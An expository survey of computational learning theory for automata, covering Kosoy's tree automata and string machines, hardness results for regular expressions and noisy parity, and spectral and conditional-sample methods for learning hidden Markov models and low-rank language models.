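Programs have syntax trees, so a tree automaton can express a belief about what they will output. For example, two states, Even and Odd, are enough to predict whether an arithmetic expression gives an even number. In (123 × 456) + 7, odd times even is even, and even plus odd is odd, so the result is odd. The automaton predicts this without calculating the result, and it is also correct about infinitely many other expressions.

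Kosoy wants agents to have such beliefs because they can't run every program whose output matters to them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes "metacognitive" agents, which can act in the outside world and also run programs of their choice and observe the outputs. Mistakes in the outside world can be irreversible, but running a program rarely does lasting harm, though Kosoy mentions code that exploits a hardware flaw as a possible exception. An agent could therefore learn about computations by trial and error and use what it learns to make better plans. Kosoy turned to trees because ordinary automata suit observations that arrive one after another, and facts about programs have no natural order.

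She proposes learning these beliefs with the two kinds of query that L* uses. To make a membership query, the agent runs a program. This is one of the few settings in which a learner can ask about any example, although each answer takes as long as the program takes to run. In place of equivalence queries, the agent can use random tests or its own wrong predictions, as other learners without a perfect teacher do. If a correct automaton with n states exists, the tree version of L* then makes at most n wrong predictions.

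Kosoy hopes to extend this to planning. The agent would plan as if its current beliefs about programs were true, and a plan that did worse than expected would yield a counterexample to those beliefs. She assumes that such a counterexample can always be found and that planning with the simplified beliefs is feasible. She poses the extension as a research question and has no theorem yet.

A more basic difficulty is that a correct automaton usually doesn't exist. No algorithm can predict the outputs of all programs in a general-purpose language, so a finite automaton can't either. On such a language, L* would keep receiving counterexamples and adding states forever. Its guarantee covers only limited questions, such as whether an arithmetic expression has an even value. Kosoy acknowledges that the truth lies outside the hypothesis class here, and suggests infra-Bayesian beliefs, which can leave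 some outputs unspecified. The theorems about L* and its tree versions don't cover such beliefs.

### Repeated subroutines and large automata

Kosoy also points out two limits of tree automata themselves. The first is that a probabilistic tree automaton treats copies of the same subroutine as unrelated. Suppose an agent thinks that a subroutine h, which it hasn't run, is equally likely to return true or false. A program that returns true only if two copies of h give different answers must return false. But the automaton chooses a state for each copy separately, so it assigns a probability of one half to "true".

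To solve this problem, Kosoy has sketched a more general theory of automata. It uses operads, mathematical structures that describe operations with several inputs and how they plug into one another. An ordinary tree automaton corresponds to the simplest case, in which different trees always count as different objects. Other operads can include equations, so that two expressions with the same meaning must lead to the same state. Kosoy doesn't know which operads allow efficient computation, and she suspects that requiring finitely many states would be too restrictive for some of the most interesting ones.

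Such equations can already help with learning. *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) gives the learner rewriting rules as advice, such as a rule that swapping the two sides of an "and" makes no difference. The learner uses the rules to answer some equivalence queries itself, which greatly reduced the number of queries in experiments. But drawing conclusions from arbitrary rules is computationally hard, so the method relies on restricted types of rules.

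Kosoy's sketch also replaces trees with graphs in which a program can define a subroutine once and use it in several places. Such a graph can describe the tree with a billion leaves in 31 nodes. When outputs are uncertain, the automaton reads random bits from a shared source, so identical subroutines get identical bits and the two copies of h always agree.

Kosoy presents all this as a sketch without full proofs and warns that it may contain errors. David Jaz Myers found one in the part about transducers, which are automata that read an input and produce an output. The faulty construction was supposed to ensure that connecting two transducers always gives another transducer. Kosoy has no working replacement but thinks a change of setting would probably repair it.

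The other limit is size, which branching makes worse. If an automaton needs a billion states to track 30 yes-or-no facts about each subprogram, its table for a single symbol of rank 2 has about 10^18 entries. Kosoy therefore wants the number of queries to depend on the length of a short description of the automaton, and she proposes string machines for such descriptions. Whether any learner can achieve this is an open question.

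## Automata given by short descriptions

A succinct representation of an automaton is a description that can be exponentially smaller than a list of its states. For example, six small automata can check whether a string's length is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each one tracks the remainder after division by its number, so it needs that many states, and the six have 41 states in total. Together they are a succinct representation of a single DFA that accepts only the strings that pass all six tests. That DFA needs 30,030 states, the product of the six numbers, because it has to track the length's remainder after division by 30,030. Adding automata for 17 and 19 brings the total for the small automata to 77 states, while the single DFA grows to 9,699,690.

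The amount of data needed depends on the number of possible descriptions, so it stays small. There are at most 41^82 · 2^81 lists of automata with two letters and 41 states in total. At the same error and confidence as before, the counting bound is about 7,300 examples, compared with 12.8 million for arbitrary DFAs with 30,030 states. But the usual algorithms build the single automaton instead of the list. Even with Rivest and Schapire's way of using counterexamples, the table in L* could grow to 2.7 billion entries. An algorithm that writes out every state can take time exponential in the length of the description.

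This example has a shortcut. If a learner knows that the language contains exactly the strings whose length is a multiple of some unknown number, it can take the greatest common divisor of the accepted strings' lengths. The set of strings whose length is a multiple of that divisor fits every example. Whether a whole class of short descriptions has such a shortcut depends on the kind of description.

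### Regular expressions

A regular expression builds a language out of single letters with three operations. The expression 0|1 means "0 or 1", writing two expressions side by side means one followed by the other, and a star means any number of repetitions. For example, (0|1)\*1(0|1)(0|1) describes the strings whose third symbol from the end is a 1. Adding seven more copies of (0|1) at the end gives the same rule for the tenth symbol from the end. A DFA for that rule needs 1,024 states, one for each possible sequence of the last ten symbols.

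In the opposite direction, some small DFAs have only exponentially long regular expressions. Kearns and Valiant's hardness result for small DFAs therefore doesn't carry over to short regular expressions, and neither does the efficiency of Angluin's L*. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) settled most of the question of whether short regular expressions can be learned efficiently, and nearly all its answers are negative.

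Their first proof translates DNF formulas into regular expressions. On three-bit strings, "(the first bit is 1 and the third is 0) or the second bit is 1" becomes

1(0|1)0 | (0|1)1(0|1).

An efficient learner for short regular expressions would therefore also learn short DNF formulas. Any one of three assumptions rules out learning these formulas efficiently, even for learners that do only slightly better than guessing: that the local pseudorandom generators Daniely and Vardi used exist, that random logical formulas are hard to refute (random K-SAT), or that sparse noisy parity is hard. In sparse noisy parity, a learner must find a hidden parity rule from equations that each involve few variables and are sometimes wrong.

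For uniformly random strings, this translation is not enough, because nobody knows whether DNF formulas are hard to learn from such strings. The best known algorithms for learning them take only slightly more than polynomial time. Attias and colleagues instead adapt Daniely and Vardi's construction so that a short regular expression can compute the generator's output. The proof works even without the star if the expression's length can grow in proportion to that of the strings.

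Membership queries make DFAs efficiently learnable, but they don't do the same for regular expressions. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that such queries make no essential difference to learning DNF formulas if suitable one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. By the translation, the same holds for regular expressions when the learner must succeed on every distribution.

Adding an operation for "and" (intersection) or "not" (complement) makes expressions even more compact, and harder to learn. Any Boolean formula can then be written as an expression of similar size. Each condition on one bit becomes an expression that fixes that bit and leaves the others open, and the added operation helps combine these expressions as the formula combines its conditions. Michael Kharitonov proved in 1993 that formulas are hard to learn from uniformly random strings, even with membership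 queries, so the extended expressions are also hard to learn in this setting.

| Operations allowed | Distribution of strings | Membership queries | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| or, sequence, star | arbitrary | no | local generators, random K-SAT or sparse noisy parity |
| or, sequence, star | uniform | no | local generators |
| or, sequence, star | arbitrary | yes | one-way functions, plus any assumption from the first row |
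| the same, plus intersection or complement | uniform | yes | RSA, factoring Blum integers, or recognising squares modulo a composite number |

All four results cover improper learners. They also hold for expressions much shorter than the strings, with length n^c for n-bit strings and any fixed c > 0. The remaining open case is learning ordinary expressions with membership queries and uniformly random strings.

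Attias and colleagues conclude that the measure of size matters more than the class of languages. On strings of a fixed length, every rule has both a DFA and a regular expression, so the two formalisms differ only in which rules have small representations. The same applies to Kosoy's search for a prior that favours short descriptions, since the description language determines which hypotheses the learner has to find quickly.

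### Nondeterministic and residual automata

Every regular expression has an equivalent nondeterministic automaton of similar size, so the hardness results for expressions also apply to nondeterministic automata. One of these results is that learning is hard even with membership queries, which Angluin and Kharitonov had already proved for nondeterministic automata, assuming RSA is secure.

L* can't learn small nondeterministic automata directly because it finds states by comparing which continuations are accepted after different prefixes. A state of a nondeterministic automaton may accept a set of continuations that doesn't match the set for any prefix, so no row of L*'s table would correspond to it.

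François Denis, Aurélien Lemay and Alain Terlutte therefore defined residual automata, which are nondeterministic automata whose states do all correspond to prefixes. An algorithm called NL*, by Benedikt Bollig and colleagues, learns them by looking for rows of the table that are combinations of other rows. Consider the strings whose second symbol from the end is a 1:

| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by 0 |
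|---|---|---|
| empty string | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 10 | yes | no |
| 11 | yes | yes |

L* turns each of these four rows into a state. The row for 11 has a "yes" exactly where the row for 1 or the row for 10 has one, so NL* gives 11 no state of its own and lets the automaton be in the states for 1 and 10 at the same time. This saves only one state here, but when the language depends on the tenth symbol from the end, the residual automaton has 11 states and the DFA has 1,024.

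NL* produces a shorter description than a DFA, but the bound on its queries is still polynomial in the number of states of the smallest DFA. Fisman reports that the smallest residual automaton, the kind NL* learns, can be exponentially larger than the smallest nondeterministic one. A related algorithm, AL*, learns alternating automata, which can require that several paths all accept. These can be doubly exponentially smaller than DFAs, but choosing the smallest set of rows to build one from is NP-hard.

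### Products and cascades

The six counters form a product, in which the parts run side by side and don't affect one another. In a cascade, later parts can also read the outputs of earlier ones. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of simple parts can reproduce any finite automaton. Some of these parts are flip-flops, which store one bit that the input can set, reset or leave alone. The others correspond to simple groups, and the most familiar are counters modulo a prime. Describing automata as cascades therefore excludes no regular language, but it gives some very large automata short descriptions.

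Ronca and colleagues proved sample bounds that show how much data this can save. In tasks like their bridge-building example, the DFA can double in size with each new subtask, but they define a class of cascades for which the number of examples needed grows at most as the square of the number of subtasks. The parts can also be counters. If the factory requires 13 pieces of wood, 5 pieces of iron and fire, or else 7 pieces of steel, counters can replace three of the flip-flops, and the cascade stays simple even though the equivalent DFA has more than 700 states.

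The savings depend on how each part uses its inputs. If a part can apply any rule to m yes-or-no inputs, specifying the rule takes 2^m bits, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. In the crafting tasks, the parts use only simple combinations of "and" and "or", so their rules take few bits to specify.

These bounds don't come with an efficient learning algorithm, and Ronca and colleagues name finding one as the next step. If RSA is secure, no such algorithm can work for all cascades of small automata. A cascade can run several automata in parallel and have its last part accept only if they all accept, so cascades can express intersections of automata, which Angluin and Kharitonov proved hard to learn under this assumption, even with membership queries.

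The problem becomes much easier if the learner can see each part's output. With six separate answers for each string, it could run L* once for each counter and would never deal with more than 13 states at a time. Joshua Moerman's 2018 algorithm for product automata uses this idea, and in some cases it needs exponentially fewer queries than learning the whole product. If the learner sees only the combined answer, it can't tell from a "no" which counter failed.

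### String machines

Kosoy's string machines are a more ambitious language for describing automata. A string machine is a diagram whose boxes are transducers and whose wires carry the transducers' inputs and outputs, which can be strings or states. The name comes from string diagrams, a notation in category theory. Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, argue that if practical machine learning approximates learning over automata, it must exploit some space-saving structure of this kind, because it couldn't handle exponentially many states.

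Kosoy's first example is a machine that checks whether a sequence repeats with a given period. Suppose the period is 30 and the symbols are 0 and 1. The first of 30 boxes checks that positions 1, 31, 61 and so on all hold the same symbol, the second checks positions 2, 32, 62 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern. Each box needs at most 91 states, one for each combination of the 30 positions in the cycle and the three possibilities for its symbol (0, 1 or still unknown), plus one for failure. If the check succeeds, the box passes the sequence on unchanged. Otherwise it sends an error marker, which all later boxes pass along.

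The 30 boxes have at most 2,730 states in total. A single DFA would need more than a billion, because its state after 30 symbols has to encode all 30. Kosoy thinks that any regular expression for this language is exponentially long too. She also describes how string machines can simulate a nondeterministic automaton without listing all the sets of states it might be in.

A box called the meta-vertex lets a string machine build another string machine and run it. Çataltepe and Kosoy use it to recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, which no finite automaton can do. One transducer reads the string and builds a chain of checkers, one for each letter, in reverse order. Each checker removes the first letter of its input if it matches the checker's own letter, and outputs an error marker otherwise. The meta-vertex then feeds the original string into the chain. For 0110,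 the checkers' letters are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every letter is removed. For 011, the first checker's letter is 1 but the string starts with 0, so the test fails.

How much the meta-vertex adds is not fully known. Çataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that finite-state machines without it recognise only regular languages, and they sketch a proof. They expect machines with it to recognise only context-free languages, but this seems too restrictive. A machine could make three copies of its input, keep only the a's in one, the b's in another and the c's in the third, and use the same kind of chain to compare their lengths. If it also checked the order of the letters, it would recognise the strings made of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order, which are a standard example of a language that is not context-free. Kosoy notes that machines could simulate any Turing machine if they could build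 further machines with no limit on the number of levels.

Even simple diagrams can take very long to run. A box that writes every symbol twice doubles its input, so a chain of 30 such boxes turns one symbol into more than a billion. For a fixed diagram of finite-state transducers without a meta-vertex, Çataltepe and Kosoy prove that the total size of the boxes' main inputs grows at most in proportion to the size of the diagram's inputs, under mild conditions on the transducers. They also give conditions under which this total stays polynomial as the number of boxes grows:

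- Each box may add at most a polynomial amount to what it receives.
- Each box may multiply the size by at most a fixed factor.
- The number of boxes that multiply at all may grow only logarithmically.

With 1,000 boxes, for example, ten doublings multiply the size by 1,024, which is still manageable. The bounds give running times if each box processes its own input quickly. They don't yet provide a measure of description length that also limits the running time of machines that build other machines.

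These results are about running a string machine that is already specified. Nobody has proved that a learner can efficiently find one from data, and if RSA is secure, no learner can do so for the whole language. A chain of boxes can represent an intersection of automata, as in the periodic example, so Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem also applies here. An efficient learner would have to be limited to part of the language or get more information than membership queries provide. One restricted case where efficient prediction is possible is highly repetitive sequences, which can be generated by short descriptions called straight-line programs.

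### Seeing the intermediate states

One kind of extra information is the machine's state while it is still reading. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study a learner that must predict the state an unknown semiautomaton reaches after T letters. The learner receives random words and can ask which state the machine reaches after any given number of letters, with each answer counted as one unit of feedback. The states represent the intermediate steps a language model writes down when reasoning through a problem.

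A learner that asks for every state along each word needs a number of state labels that grows in proportion to T. A learner that asks only for final states needs at least as many in the worst case, and the cryptographic hardness results then apply too. Rajaraman and colleagues do better with the AutoLearn algorithm, which cuts each word into pieces, asks for the states at the cuts, and learns to predict the final state of a piece from its start state. The learner can then apply this predictor repeatedly, using the final state of each piece as the start state of the next.

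The difficulty is that errors add up. If a word has 16 pieces, an error rate of 1/64 per piece can become 1/4 for the whole word. AutoLearn reduces the error rate by boosting. It trains several predictors, each concentrating on the pieces that earlier ones got wrong, and lets them vote. With one round of cutting, the cost grows roughly like the square root of T. AutoLearn therefore cuts the pieces into smaller pieces until only single letters remain. For a word of 65,536 letters, it cuts four times, into 16 parts each time. The number of answers it needs grows like

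2^(√(log T)),

apart from smaller factors in the exponent, which is slower than any fixed power of T.

For regular expressions of length k, the data needed grows only in proportion to k, although the corresponding DFAs can have about 2^k states. Each answer lists all the places in the expression that a match could have reached so far. AutoLearn's running time depends on a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with the observed single steps, and the guarantee assumes this subroutine exists. For regular expressions, an elimination method would work. The learner starts by assuming that every letter allows a move from any place to any other, and deletes each move that an observed step contradicts. The result may be a nondeterministic automaton rather than an expression, and the data needed grows with k² instead of k, but the computation is easy. Short regular expressions are therefore hard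 to learn mainly because their states are normally hidden.

In a second version of the problem, the learner can only guess a state and find out whether the guess is right, but it starts with a weak model that can solve short blocks of a problem. Suppose the model solves each block half the time, independently, and the problem has 20 blocks. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. But if the learner checks its guess after every block, it can retry each block until the answer is right, which takes about two attempts per block. Rajaraman and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, and the resources it needs depend on how well the model handles short blocks.

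Both methods work because each piece of the problem is a smaller problem of the same kind. This requires the next state to depend only on the current state and the next letter, with no randomness. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes transformers that use the whole preceding text.

Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, show that intermediate information can also help when no particular machine produces the language. Their learner sees more and more strings from an unknown language and must eventually settle on the right language, which is called identification in the limit. For any collection of languages, they define annotations that make this possible, and the number of annotation symbols grows only linearly with the size of the original alphabet. But identification in the limit sets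 no bound on the data or computing time the learner needs.

### Transformers and the cost of brevity

Transformers can describe some languages far more briefly than automata can. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) construct languages for which a transformer's size grows only polynomially with a number n, while every finite automaton needs at least about 2^(2^n) states. For n = 10, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits. They use a simplified transformer in which each position attends only to the other position with the highest score.

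The proof uses strings that record a count in binary, from all 0s to all 1s, with one row for each number. Each row has 2^n digits, and each digit comes with its column number, which takes about n bits to write. The transformer attends from each digit to the most recent earlier position with the same column number, which is the digit directly above. It can then check that each row is one more than the row before it. An accepted string has to contain the entire count, so it has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

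No small automaton can accept only such long strings. If an automaton accepts a string with at least as many symbols as it has states, it must visit some state twice. Removing the symbols read between the two visits leaves a shorter string that it also accepts, so the shortest accepted string always has fewer symbols than the automaton has states. Bergsträßer and colleagues use related arguments to show that transformers can be exponentially smaller than recurrent neural networks, which process a string one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory.

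No transformer of this kind, however large, can check whether a string of identical letters has even length, which the simplest of the six counters can do. So being able to describe some languages briefly doesn't make these transformers more powerful overall.

Short descriptions also make verification harder. Checking whether a DFA accepts any string, or whether two DFAs accept the same strings, takes polynomial time. For these transformers, both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case they require memory exponential in the size of the network. Computer scientists have proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems. This matters for safety because claiming that a network never produces a forbidden output means claiming that the set of inputs that lead to one is empty.

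Simpler descriptions have the same problem. For a list of DFAs, deciding whether any string satisfies all of them is PSPACE-complete, which also limits how well an agent can plan with such a list as its model of the world. But these are worst cases, and the proof for transformers relies on networks that encode enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for restricted kinds of transformer that can't encode such counters and may be easier to verify. They leave open whether training can find the very short descriptions that their theorem shows exist, and report that the experimental evidence is mixed.

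## Probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models

A probabilistic automaton generates strings instead of accepting or rejecting them, so it can describe a random source such as speech, text or a noisy sensor. The learner sees a sample of strings from the source and has to find a model that produces every string about as often as the source does. A moderate sample contains enough information for this, but an efficient algorithm that worked for all small automata would also solve parity with noise, a problem most researchers believe is intractable. Efficient methods exist for sources with extra structure, and for learners that can choose how a string begins.

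### Three models of a random source

In a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), each state has a probability for every symbol it might emit next and a probability of stopping. The current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state. Anyone who knows the automaton can therefore follow its state by reading its output, and the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along a single path.

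In a general probabilistic automaton, the same state and symbol can lead to several next states. Many paths may therefore produce the same string, and the string's probability is the sum of their probabilities. *On the Computational Complexity of Approximating Distributions by Probabilistic Automata* (Abe and Warmuth, 1992) gives a three-state example in which five paths can produce the string aab. Their probabilities are 0.012, 0.003, 0.144, 0.0005 and 0.024, which add up to 0.1835 for the string.

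In a hidden Markov model (HMM), each hidden state emits a symbol from its own distribution, and the model then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state. Palmer and Goldberg (2007), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance*, note that HMMs and general probabilistic automata have essentially the same expressive power. Probabilistic deterministic finite state automata (PDFAs) are less expressive than either.

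An example with two coins shows the difference. One is fair, and the other lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it out of sight, announces the result, and swaps coins with probability 10% before each later toss. This is an HMM with two hidden states. After one, two and three heads in a row, the probability that the next toss uses the biased coin is about 61%, 69% and 74%, and it keeps rising towards 80.5% with each further head without ever reaching it. Since every length of run gives a different forecast for the next toss, a PDFA would need infinitely many states to generate sequences with the same probabilities.

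### Measuring the error

There is no separate label to predict here, so the error has to compare two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the source gives a string x the probability D(x) and the learner's model gives it Q(x), the divergence is

KL(D‖Q) = Σ D(x) log₂(D(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all strings. It equals the average number of extra bits per string that someone wastes by compressing the source's output with a code designed for Q. For a fair coin and a model that expects 75% heads, the waste is about 0.21 bits per toss. The divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a string that the source can produce, so learning algorithms keep all their estimated probabilities slightly above zero.

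The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q assign to the same event. It is 0.25 in the coin example. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but not vice versa.

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) also distinguishes two forms of learned model. An evaluator computes the probability of any given string, while a generator produces random strings with the right frequencies. Sometimes only a generator can be learned efficiently. In one of the paper's examples, the source tosses a biased coin and hides the result in a number y. For heads, y is a square modulo a large number N, and for tails it isn't. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are heads without knowing the factors of N, so no efficient learner can find an evaluator.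 But multiplying an observed y by a fresh random square gives a new number with the same hidden result. A learner can therefore generate good imitations by storing its sample and multiplying numbers from it by random squares.

### Parity with noise

Kearns and colleagues proved that PDFAs are hard to learn by building a small one around a parity rule. It emits 99 fair random bits, then a final bit that equals the parity of the bits at some hidden set of positions, except that it is flipped with probability 10%. As in the noiseless case, about 200 states are enough, arranged in two parallel tracks, one for even parity so far and one for odd.

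Suppose a learner finds a good evaluator for this source. It can then work out the parity of any 99 bits by comparing the probability of those bits followed by 0 with their probability followed by 1, and choosing the more probable final bit. So an efficient learner for PDFAs would also learn parity rules from random examples with 10% of the labels wrong.

Gaussian elimination solves this problem easily when there is no noise. But it works by adding equations together, which compounds the errors if each equation has a 10% chance of being wrong. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of 50 is right about 50.0007% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

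The data still identify the correct set of positions, which agrees with about 90% of the labels, while each wrong set agrees with about half. With 1,000 examples, the correct set is almost certainly the only one that agrees with more than 70% of them. But checking every set means trying about 6 × 10^29 candidates, and all known faster methods still take more than polynomial time. In December 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty still described the problem as "widely believed to be computationally intractable" in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*.

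The hardness result applies to evaluators of any form, not only automata, and holds even for a two-symbol alphabet. It leaves open whether an efficient learner could find a generator for every PDFA. For generators, Kearns and colleagues proved hardness only for the much larger class of distributions that polynomial-size circuits can produce, and their proof assumes that one-way functions exist.

### Fitting the best model

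Abe and Warmuth had already separated the data from the computation two years earlier, in a more demanding setting. Their source can be anything at all, and the learner has to find a general probabilistic automaton that is nearly as good as the best one with s states. They proved that the number of strings needed grows, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

s² · a · (n/ε)²,

where a is the number of letters, n the length of the strings and ε the permitted excess in KL divergence. The factor s²a is the number of transition probabilities, which is 20,000 for 100 states and two letters. The data needed are therefore about proportional to the number of quantities to estimate.

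Abe and Warmuth proved that an efficient learner exists exactly when an efficient randomised algorithm can find probabilities that nearly maximise the likelihood of the observed sample. They then showed that this is hard even for two states if the alphabet can grow. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm given a single string of length m can always find a two-state automaton whose likelihood is within a factor of 2^(m^(1−c)) of the best, for any constant c > 0. For 10,000 symbols and c = 1/2, this factor is 2^100. A one-state automaton that copies the letter frequencies always comes within a factor of 2^10,000.

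This result is about proper learners, which here must output a two-state automaton. If the number of states and the alphabet are fixed, Abe and Warmuth's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the string length and the accuracy, but the exponent grows with the number of transitions.

### Distinguishable states

PDFAs can be learned efficiently if their states behave differently enough. Two states are μ-distinguishable if, for some string, the probability of generating exactly that string and then stopping differs by at least μ between them. An automaton's distinguishability is the largest μ for which every pair of its states is μ-distinguishable. *On the Learnability and Usage of Acyclic Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Ron, Singer and Tishby) gave an efficient algorithm for distinguishable automata without loops. *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Clark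 and Thollard, 2004) extended it to automata with loops.

Clark and Thollard's algorithm builds the automaton one arrow at a time. It begins with a single node for the start state, which stores a sample of complete strings. For each node and letter without an arrow, it collects the endings of strings that pass through that node and continue with that letter. Once it has enough endings, it compares their frequencies with those stored at every existing node. If every ending's frequency is within μ/2 of its frequency at some node, the arrow leads to that node. Otherwise, the arrow leads to a new node. The algorithm repeats this with fresh data until the remaining missing arrows are all too rare to test, then sends them to one catch-all node. Finally, it estimates the probability of each symbol at each node.

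The comparison resembles the one in L*, but uses frequencies instead of membership queries. The amount of data needed is polynomial in the number of states, 1/μ, the accuracy parameters and a bound on the expected length of the strings generated from any state. The length bound is necessary because of loops that the source rarely enters. A state that the source enters once in a million strings will probably never appear in the sample. But if the source then emits a million symbols there on average, errors in that state can contribute as much to the KL divergence as errors in a state that the source enters once in every string.

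Clark and Thollard's polynomial formula requires more than 10^33 strings at each step for 100 states, two letters, an expected length of at most 10, a divergence of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%. They chose the formula to make the proof work, so it is a poor guide to how much data the method needs in practice.

In the noisy parity automaton, μ is exponentially small. If two states are at the same position on opposite tracks, with 50 random bits still to come before the final bit, any particular ending has probability 0.9 × 2^(−50) from one state and 0.1 × 2^(−50) from the other. The difference is about 7 × 10^(−16), and an algorithm whose data requirement grows like 1/μ² would need about 2 × 10^30 strings to detect it. States nearer the start are even harder to tell apart.

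A source with a small μ can still be easy to learn. For example, an automaton that emits exactly 100 fair coin tosses has a tiny μ, because each complete ending from its early states is extremely unlikely, but its distribution is trivial to learn. This raises the question of whether a better analysis could replace μ with a less restrictive measure.

In *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, Balle, Castro and Gavaldà proved that algorithms of this type can't avoid the dependence on μ. They define a query in which the learner names two sets of prefixes and receives an estimate, within a tolerance, of the largest difference between the probability of any one ending after the first set and its probability after the second. The known algorithms for PDFAs need only these queries and ordinary statistical queries. They showed that, for any c < 1, every such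 algorithm with reasonable tolerances needs more than (1/μ)^c queries on some automata.

The theorem's hard cases are noiseless parity rules, which Gaussian elimination learns efficiently. The theorem therefore limits one style of algorithm and doesn't show that a small μ makes learning impossible. A faster method would have to use its sample very differently from the algorithms the theorem covers.

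### The Hankel matrix and the spectral algorithm

Another kind of structure comes from linear algebra. The Hankel matrix of a source has a row for every prefix and a column for every continuation, and each entry is the probability of that prefix followed by that continuation. It has the same layout as the table in L*, with probabilities in place of yes and no. Its rank is the smallest number of rows whose linear combinations give all the others. As *Learning Weighted Automata* explains, this rank is closely tied to the size of the smallest weighted automaton that computes the same probabilities.

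An HMM with S hidden states has rank at most S because the past can affect the future only through the current hidden state. Every forecast is therefore a mixture of S basic forecasts, one for each state. The learner can't observe these basic forecasts, but it can use forecasts made after particular prefixes instead.

In the two-coin example, the probability that the next toss is heads is 74.6% after one head, 59.3% after one tail and 77.7% after two heads. These numbers satisfy

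(after two heads) = 1.207 × (after one head) − 0.207 × (after one tail).

The same weights work for every future event, such as five tails in a row or heads on the twentieth toss. Once the learner knows these weights for all four pairs of tosses, it can update its forecast after each new toss and calculate the probability of a sequence of any length. The learner can find the weights from the frequencies of three consecutive tosses alone.

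In matrix form, each symbol o has an S × S matrix A(o), which multiplies the probability of each hidden state by that state's chance of emitting o and then applies the transition probabilities. The probability of a whole sequence is

Pr[x₁ … x_T] = 1ᵀ A(x_T) … A(x₁) μ₀,

where μ₀ lists the probabilities of the initial states and 1ᵀ adds up the entries of the result. For the coins, μ₀ is (0.5, 0.5). A head turns this into (0.45, 0.25), whose sum, 0.7, is the probability of heads. The possible swap then changes it to (0.43, 0.27), ready for the next toss.

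Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch found the first polynomial-time algorithms for learning HMMs of this kind. Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang later developed the spectral algorithm, which estimates the matrices A(o) from short sequences. The algorithm counts how often each single symbol, pair and triple occurs at the start of the sample strings. It arranges the pair frequencies in a table. The true table has rank S, but sampling errors usually give the estimated table a higher rank. The algorithm therefore uses a singular value decomposition and keeps only the S directions that account for most of the table. It then solves a linear equation for each symbol to obtain A(o) in these new coordinates. The coordinates differ from the hidden states, but the difference cancels when the matrices are multiplied together.

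Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) describe the method's conditions in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*. The emission and transition matrices must both have full column rank. This means that no state's distribution over symbols can be a linear combination of other states' distributions, and the same holds for the distributions over next states. Every hidden state must also have a nonzero probability at the start, or the short counts would contain no information about it. The two coins meet all these conditions.

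An HMM with more states than symbols can't meet the rank conditions, because its emission matrix has one column per state and fewer entries in each column than there are columns, so the columns can't be linearly independent. This excludes most automata over small alphabets, including noisy parity. In the parity source, the frequencies of triples match those of fair coin tosses unless nearly all the positions outside the triple are irrelevant. Later algorithms relax the conditions by using longer stretches of observations or assuming sparse transitions, but Mossel and Roch conjectured that the models that fail the rank conditions are exactly the ones that are hard to learn.

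Low rank alone is therefore not enough for efficient learning. At any point in a noisy parity string, only two forecasts are possible, one for each track, so the Hankel matrix for that point has rank at most 2. But to detect the second dimension, a learner would have to compare long prefixes and long continuations that almost never occur twice in a sample. More generally, Wu (2020) notes in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* that a finite part of the matrix is sufficient if it has full rank, but that it isn't always clear how to find such a part.

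### Choosing how the string begins

Kakade and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose a prefix and receive a random continuation, called a conditional sample. This kind of query is the probabilistic counterpart of a membership query, and they compare it to asking human annotators to complete prompts.

Conditional samples make noisy parity easy. The learner chooses a prefix with a 1 at one position and 0s everywhere else, and asks for the final bit several times. Without noise, the bit is 1 if and only if that position is in the hidden set, so the majority answer almost certainly shows whether it is. For 99 positions and 10% noise, 31 answers per position, or about 3,100 in total, identify the whole set with probability above 99%.

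Kakade and colleagues adapted L* to cover other sources. In the simplest version, the learner can ask for the exact probability of any continuation after any prefix. It fills in part of the Hankel matrix, calculates the weights that connect its rows, and tests the resulting model on random strings. If a prediction is wrong, the chosen prefixes don't yet span all the forecasts, and the learner uses the error to find a new prefix to add. This method learns any source of rank r in time polynomial in r, the string length and the accuracy.

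When the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues is given random continuations instead of exact probabilities, it also depends on fidelity, which measures how clearly the different forecasts stand out from sampling error. Noisy parity has high fidelity, and so do the models that earlier algorithms could learn. Some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity, and they left open whether an efficient algorithm could learn those too.

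Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an algorithm can learn any source of rank S from conditional samples, with data and running time polynomial in S, the number of symbols, the string length and the accuracy. The main obstacle was that small errors grow each time the model updates its forecast. An error that grows by 10% at each update becomes more than 10^41 times as large after 1,000 updates.

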